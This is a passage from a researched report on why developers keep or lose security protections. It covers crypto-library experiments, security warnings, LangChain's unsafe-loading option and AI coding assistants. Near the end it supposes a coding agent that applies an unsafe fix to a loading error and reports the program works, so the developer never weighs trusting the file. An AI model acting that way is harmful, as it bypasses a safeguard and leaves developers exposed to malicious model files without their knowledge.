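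Code is also an incomplete record of what developers do. A developer might have read the scanner's warning, inspected the file and correctly decided that it was harmless, as Kellas and colleagues did with Flair's model, without leaving any trace in the program. A search for recurring patterns will miss a check that only a few careful developers wrote. A model's name in a repository doesn't show whether the repository's developer saw the warning.

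## Experiments on warnings, option names and documentation

Experiments can help explain why developers keep or lose a protection. Researchers give similar developers the same task with different libraries, warnings or documentation, and compare the code they write. Most of these experiments are about cryptography, where, much as in model loading, insecure code usually runs normally, so developers get no sign of their mistake.

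### Five libraries for the same task

*Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) compared five Python encryption libraries. The researchers emailed developers on GitHub without mentioning security, assigned each volunteer a library, and asked for code that would protect people collecting sensitive information in dangerous places. They analysed the work of 256 developers.

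Three of the libraries are presented as easy to use, partly because they make technical choices for the developer. The table shows results for symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. The odds are relative to PyCrypto, the most popular library.

| Library | Claims to be easy to use | Odds of working code | Odds that working code is secure | Usability score (out of 100) |
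|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 | 63.9 |
| M2Crypto | No | 0.26 | 2.20 | 33.9 |
| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.68 | 19.34 | 67.2 |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.58 | 11.29 | 67.2 |
| Keyczar | Yes | 0.10 | 24.54 | 40.8 |

An odds ratio of 19 multiplies the odds that a solution is secure, not the share of solutions that are secure. If 20% of working PyCrypto solutions were secure, for example, the odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 19.34 would raise the share to about 83%, which is still a very large difference but roughly a fourfold one.

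Keyczar's result is less impressive than it looks, because its users produced only 23 working solutions across all the tasks, 18 of them secure. One participant who used it commented, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." Many people assigned to Keyczar gave up, and those who persisted may have been unusually capable.

Examples found online seem to explain some of the insecure code. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an outdated encryption algorithm, and nine of them mentioned blog or Stack Overflow posts that contained insecure code. The first search results for PyCrypto encryption used DES, while those for M2Crypto used AES, a secure algorithm. No M2Crypto user chose an insecure algorithm.

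In 78 of 396 solutions (19.7%), developers believed their code was secure when it wasn't. The researchers found no library or type of experience that clearly predicted this error.

In a related experiment, researchers varied the source of information instead of the library. Developers who used Stack Overflow got working code quickly, but their code was less secure than that of developers who used official documentation or books. Participants visited 20 relevant Stack Overflow pages that contained code. Thirteen included insecure code, and only three of the insecure examples came with a warning.

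### A warning with replacement code

Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, added a warning to PyCrypto without changing its functions. When a program used a weak algorithm, it still ran, but the modified library displayed the line of code responsible, an explanation of the risk, secure code to replace it and instructions for silencing the warning.

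The researchers analysed the work of 53 experienced Python developers, who used either the original or the modified library for two encryption tasks without knowing which they had. With the modified library, the warning appeared in 11 cases, and developers made the code secure in eight. With the original library, 22 pieces of code would have triggered the warning, and only one ended up secure. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

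Overall, 50.7% of solutions were secure with the modified library and 26.9% with the original. The warning probably doesn't explain the whole gap. About 25 people finished with the modified library, so eight repairs would raise its share of secure solutions by less than 20 percentage points. The modified library also had a higher dropout rate, with about 78% of those who started leaving or being excluded, compared with 55% for the original, although only five of the people who left had seen a warning.

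The warning also missed half of the insecure cases in the group using the modified library, because the researchers had written it only for certain weak algorithms. It may have encouraged false confidence when it did not appear. In the key storage task, 73% of developers with the modified library judged their code's security correctly, compared with 100% of those with the original. The groups are too small to settle this, but the effect is plausible, because someone who has seen a library warn about one mistake may expect it to catch others.

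### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Experiments on machine learning tools are rarer but have found similar overconfidence. In one, 11 people with machine learning experience at a large technology company used tools that chart how much each feature of the data affects a model's predictions. The researchers had planted problems for the participants to find. For instance, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age.

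Only four participants questioned the jump. One of the others said the explanation "clearly shows it" and that it made sense. On average, participants identified 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people, randomly assigning each person one of two tools with either genuine charts or charts relabeled to make the least important features appear the most important. The altered charts lowered people's confidence in the model. But people who saw them were no more likely to voice suspicions than people who saw genuine charts, and rated the model about as ready for use.

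Only 1.9% to 5.6% of respondents, depending on the chart, could accurately explain what its score measured, and about half misunderstood it completely. Some people in the first study trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Developers may well trust the safeguards in a popular library for the same reasons.

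Respondents faced no consequences for their survey ratings, so the ratings may overstate how readily they would deploy a bad model at work. More experienced respondents were more sceptical. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 23 data scientists, found that curiosity drove novices' use of such tools, while efficiency and caution drove experts' use.

### Prompts for people writing model cards

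Another experiment tried to improve documentation while people were writing it. The researchers built DocML, an add-on for computational notebooks, which combine code and text. DocML displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each, and points out empty ones before the author exports the card.

Sixteen people who had built and shared models took part, eight with DocML and eight without. They all learned about model cards first, then spent about 40 minutes documenting one model and developing another. Three DocML users wrote about ethical considerations, and nobody in the other group did. Groups this small could easily differ that much by chance (a Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.2). A technical fault also left one of the three without access to DocML until the end of the second task.

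The researchers had put three errors in the model card they supplied, each contradicting the code. Each group had eight people, so there were 24 possible corrections per group. DocML users made nine and the others made ten. Prompts may therefore lead authors to cover more subjects, but DocML's prompts didn't help them notice existing errors. A card with more sections could look more reliable to a downstream developer without being more accurate. The experiment didn't test whether readers understood the cards better.

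### Safe defaults and required choices

A safe default protects developers who never think about a setting. The evidence for this is fairly good, since developers got much more secure results with cryptography libraries that made more of the choices for them. But some PyCrypto users didn't specify a mode of operation (the method for encrypting data longer than one block), and the library defaulted to an insecure one.

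Defaults fail when they don't support what developers need to do. Keyczar and PyNaCl had no built-in way to check the certificates that identify websites, so participants had to find workarounds. Across all five libraries, only 22.4% of participants given this task produced working code, and none of it was secure. In machine learning, a library may remove the protection for all its users, as Kellas and colleagues found with Flair.

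Requiring an explicit choice prevents developers from overlooking a setting. The best evidence comes from differential privacy. OpenDP users, who had to supply bounds, calculated the average correctly far more often than Diffprivlib users, who could leave them out. However, the libraries also differed in other ways, and the task sheet supplied suitable bounds, which developers would have to find themselves at work.

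A required choice is also a weak safeguard if one option permits everything. The load function in LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, rebuilds saved objects. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) describes a change that limited load to LangChain's core classes by default, with "all" as a broader option. But OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026) reports that LangChain's own older code sometimes used "all" where it needed much less, which exposed some applications to attack.

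Fluid Attacks' *FLAT-0PAIL* reports that LangChain plans to make callers specify which objects the function may rebuild. This will at least make a broad permission visible in the code. But if LangChain's developers chose "all" for convenience, many users probably will too.

### LangChain's alarming option name

LangChain can save a searchable index of documents, built with the FAISS library, and load it again later using pickle. In LangChain's older documentation, the code for loading an index was a short line with no security option. The loading function now loads the file only if the developer sets allow_dangerous_deserialization to True.

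LangChain added the `allow_dangerous_deserialization` option to prevent unsafe pickle loading "without user's notice", according to LangChain's *community[minor]: Allow passing `allow_dangerous_deserialization` when loading LLM chain*, a later change that fixed a side effect of the option. Some models also required the option, but a function that loaded them as part of a larger application ignored the developer's permission, so loading failed even when the developer had allowed it.

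The option's name mentions the danger without a separate warning, and a colleague reviewing the program will see it. LangChain's error message also explains trust better than PyTorch's because it gives an example of a safe file, one that the developer created and nobody else has modified.

But developers have to set the option to True every time they load an index, whether the file is their own or a stranger's. Those who mostly load their own files will soon see the word "dangerous" in safe code, and may stop paying attention to it.

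Copying example code makes this more likely. LangChain's current FAISS page sets the option to True without explanation. The example is safe because it loads a file that the preceding line saved. Someone who copied only the loading line and used it on an index downloaded from a stranger would allow code in that file to run.

Evidence about alarming names is indirect. The survey about loading options in Keras and PyTorch suggested that wording can make people more cautious. In the cryptography experiment, users of cryptography.io wrote less secure code on the tasks that required its low-level functions, which the library calls "hazmat", short for hazardous materials. Those tasks were also different, so the result doesn't show that the name had no effect, only that an alarming name is little help to someone who has no alternative. A better test would change only the option's name and use both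 trusted and untrusted files, because a good name should make people stop before loading untrusted files without putting them off trusted ones.

### Warnings, errors and safe repairs

Gorski's experiment is strong evidence that a run-time warning can lead developers to change their code, but the conditions were favourable. The warning appeared while developers were still working on the relevant line, and every algorithm it flagged was in fact weak. The Diffusers warning, by contrast, appears after a developer has decided to turn off the safety checker, often for a reason unrelated to safety.

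The experiment was also too short to measure warning fatigue, the tendency to ignore a message after seeing it many times. Gorski and colleagues left that for a field study. Researchers who study browser warnings have recommended showing fewer of them. Developers who run the same program dozens of times a day could presumably tire of a message even faster than people browsing the web.

It is also unclear what a warning should contain. In *Listen to Developers!* (2020), Gorski, Acar and colleagues ran focus groups with 25 professional developers and collected suggestions for five core elements of a console message. Focus groups can show what information developers find missing, but not whether adding it would make their code safer.

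An error is harder to ignore than a warning because it stops the program, so the repair it suggests matters more. LangChain's message offers only the unsafe setting, and PyTorch's offers its unsafe setting first. Gorski's warning offered a secure replacement that did the same job, and in the encryption task only one of the seven developers who saw it tried to silence it. None of these experiments tested an error that stops the program and offers a safe repair, but the results for OpenDP's errors and Gorski's warning suggest that the combination would work well.

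Suggesting a safe fix is harder for model loading than for encryption. Replacing DES with AES keeps an encryption program working, but a pickle file from a stranger may have no safe equivalent. If the repository also has a safetensors copy, the error message could name that file and give the code to load it. However, two of the developers who followed Gorski's warning seemed to have difficulty getting the suggested code to run and used a different secure method instead.

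### When an AI assistant writes the code

All of these designs depend on somebody noticing an option or a message. A developer who asks an AI assistant to add a model to a product may never see either.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested how GitHub Copilot affects security code. They hired 44 professional developers through a freelancing site and told them that their code would be evaluated for both correctness and security. Each developer completed two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without any AI. One task was to open a secure connection to a server, and the other was to let an application access a user's Google account.

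| Result | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Working connection code | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Working account-access code | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Average time for account access | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Connection used an outdated or unspecified protocol version | 19 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Connection accepted any certificate | 2 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Fully secure code, either task | 0 | 0 |
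| Recognized that their connection code was insecure | 3 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Recognized that their account-access code was insecure | 5 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Copilot clearly helped people finish the harder task. Every solution had at least one serious flaw, so the experiment is less informative about Copilot's effect on security. Nobody in either group, for instance, checked that the server's name matched its certificate. Fewer people recognized insecure code when they had used Copilot, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

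Mousavi and colleagues review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In one with 47 people, those with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more overconfident. Another, with 58 students, found that critical security bugs increased by at most 10%. A third, with 25 people, found better security only on the more complex problem.

The developers' prompts help explain why Copilot didn't do more. Only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two asked for a security review and received useful recommendations but didn't follow them. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert, but Copilot first wrote code that accepted any certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. It corrected the code only when the developer asked it to check again.

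The researchers then added their own request for a security review to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases, fixed the one case that accepted any certificate, and added the missing name check in 42% of cases. Its responses on the account-access task never mentioned three of the missing protections. Asking for a review helped a good deal with some flaws, but developers could not assume it had caught them all.

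Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind the models available in late 2026, so the error rates are probably out of date. The developers' behaviour may have changed less. Based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that people using an assistant think about security when they review code rather than when they write it. The assistants in that study also tended to leave out security constraints unless asked to include them. A reviewer can more easily question an option that appears in the code, such as allow_dangerous_deserialization, than a check that the assistant left out.

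AI assistants are also starting to read documentation. LangChain's FAISS page begins by directing readers to an index file formatted for language models. In March 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub's automated audit *faiss* (2026) flagged a set of instructions for AI agents because its LangChain example set allow_dangerous_deserialization to True. This is only one file, but an agent that follows it could repeat the setting in many projects, including some that load files from strangers. If the example included a comment about which files are safe, both the agent and anyone reading the code could see it.

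An agent that runs its own code may also see an error message before the developer does. It could apply the suggested fix and report that the program works, so the developer would never consider whether to trust the model file, as the message was meant to make them do. A more careful agent could do better than most developers by checking for a safetensors copy or approving only the functions a model needs.

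Nobody appears to have published figures on how often coding assistants turn on trust_remote_code, set weights_only to False or choose similar loading options, or on how often they explain the risk. Mousavi's Java tasks are the nearest evidence. Researchers could test this directly by giving an assistant two files that cause the same loading error, one made by the developer's own program and one from an unknown account, and recording whether it treats them differently or asks where they came from.
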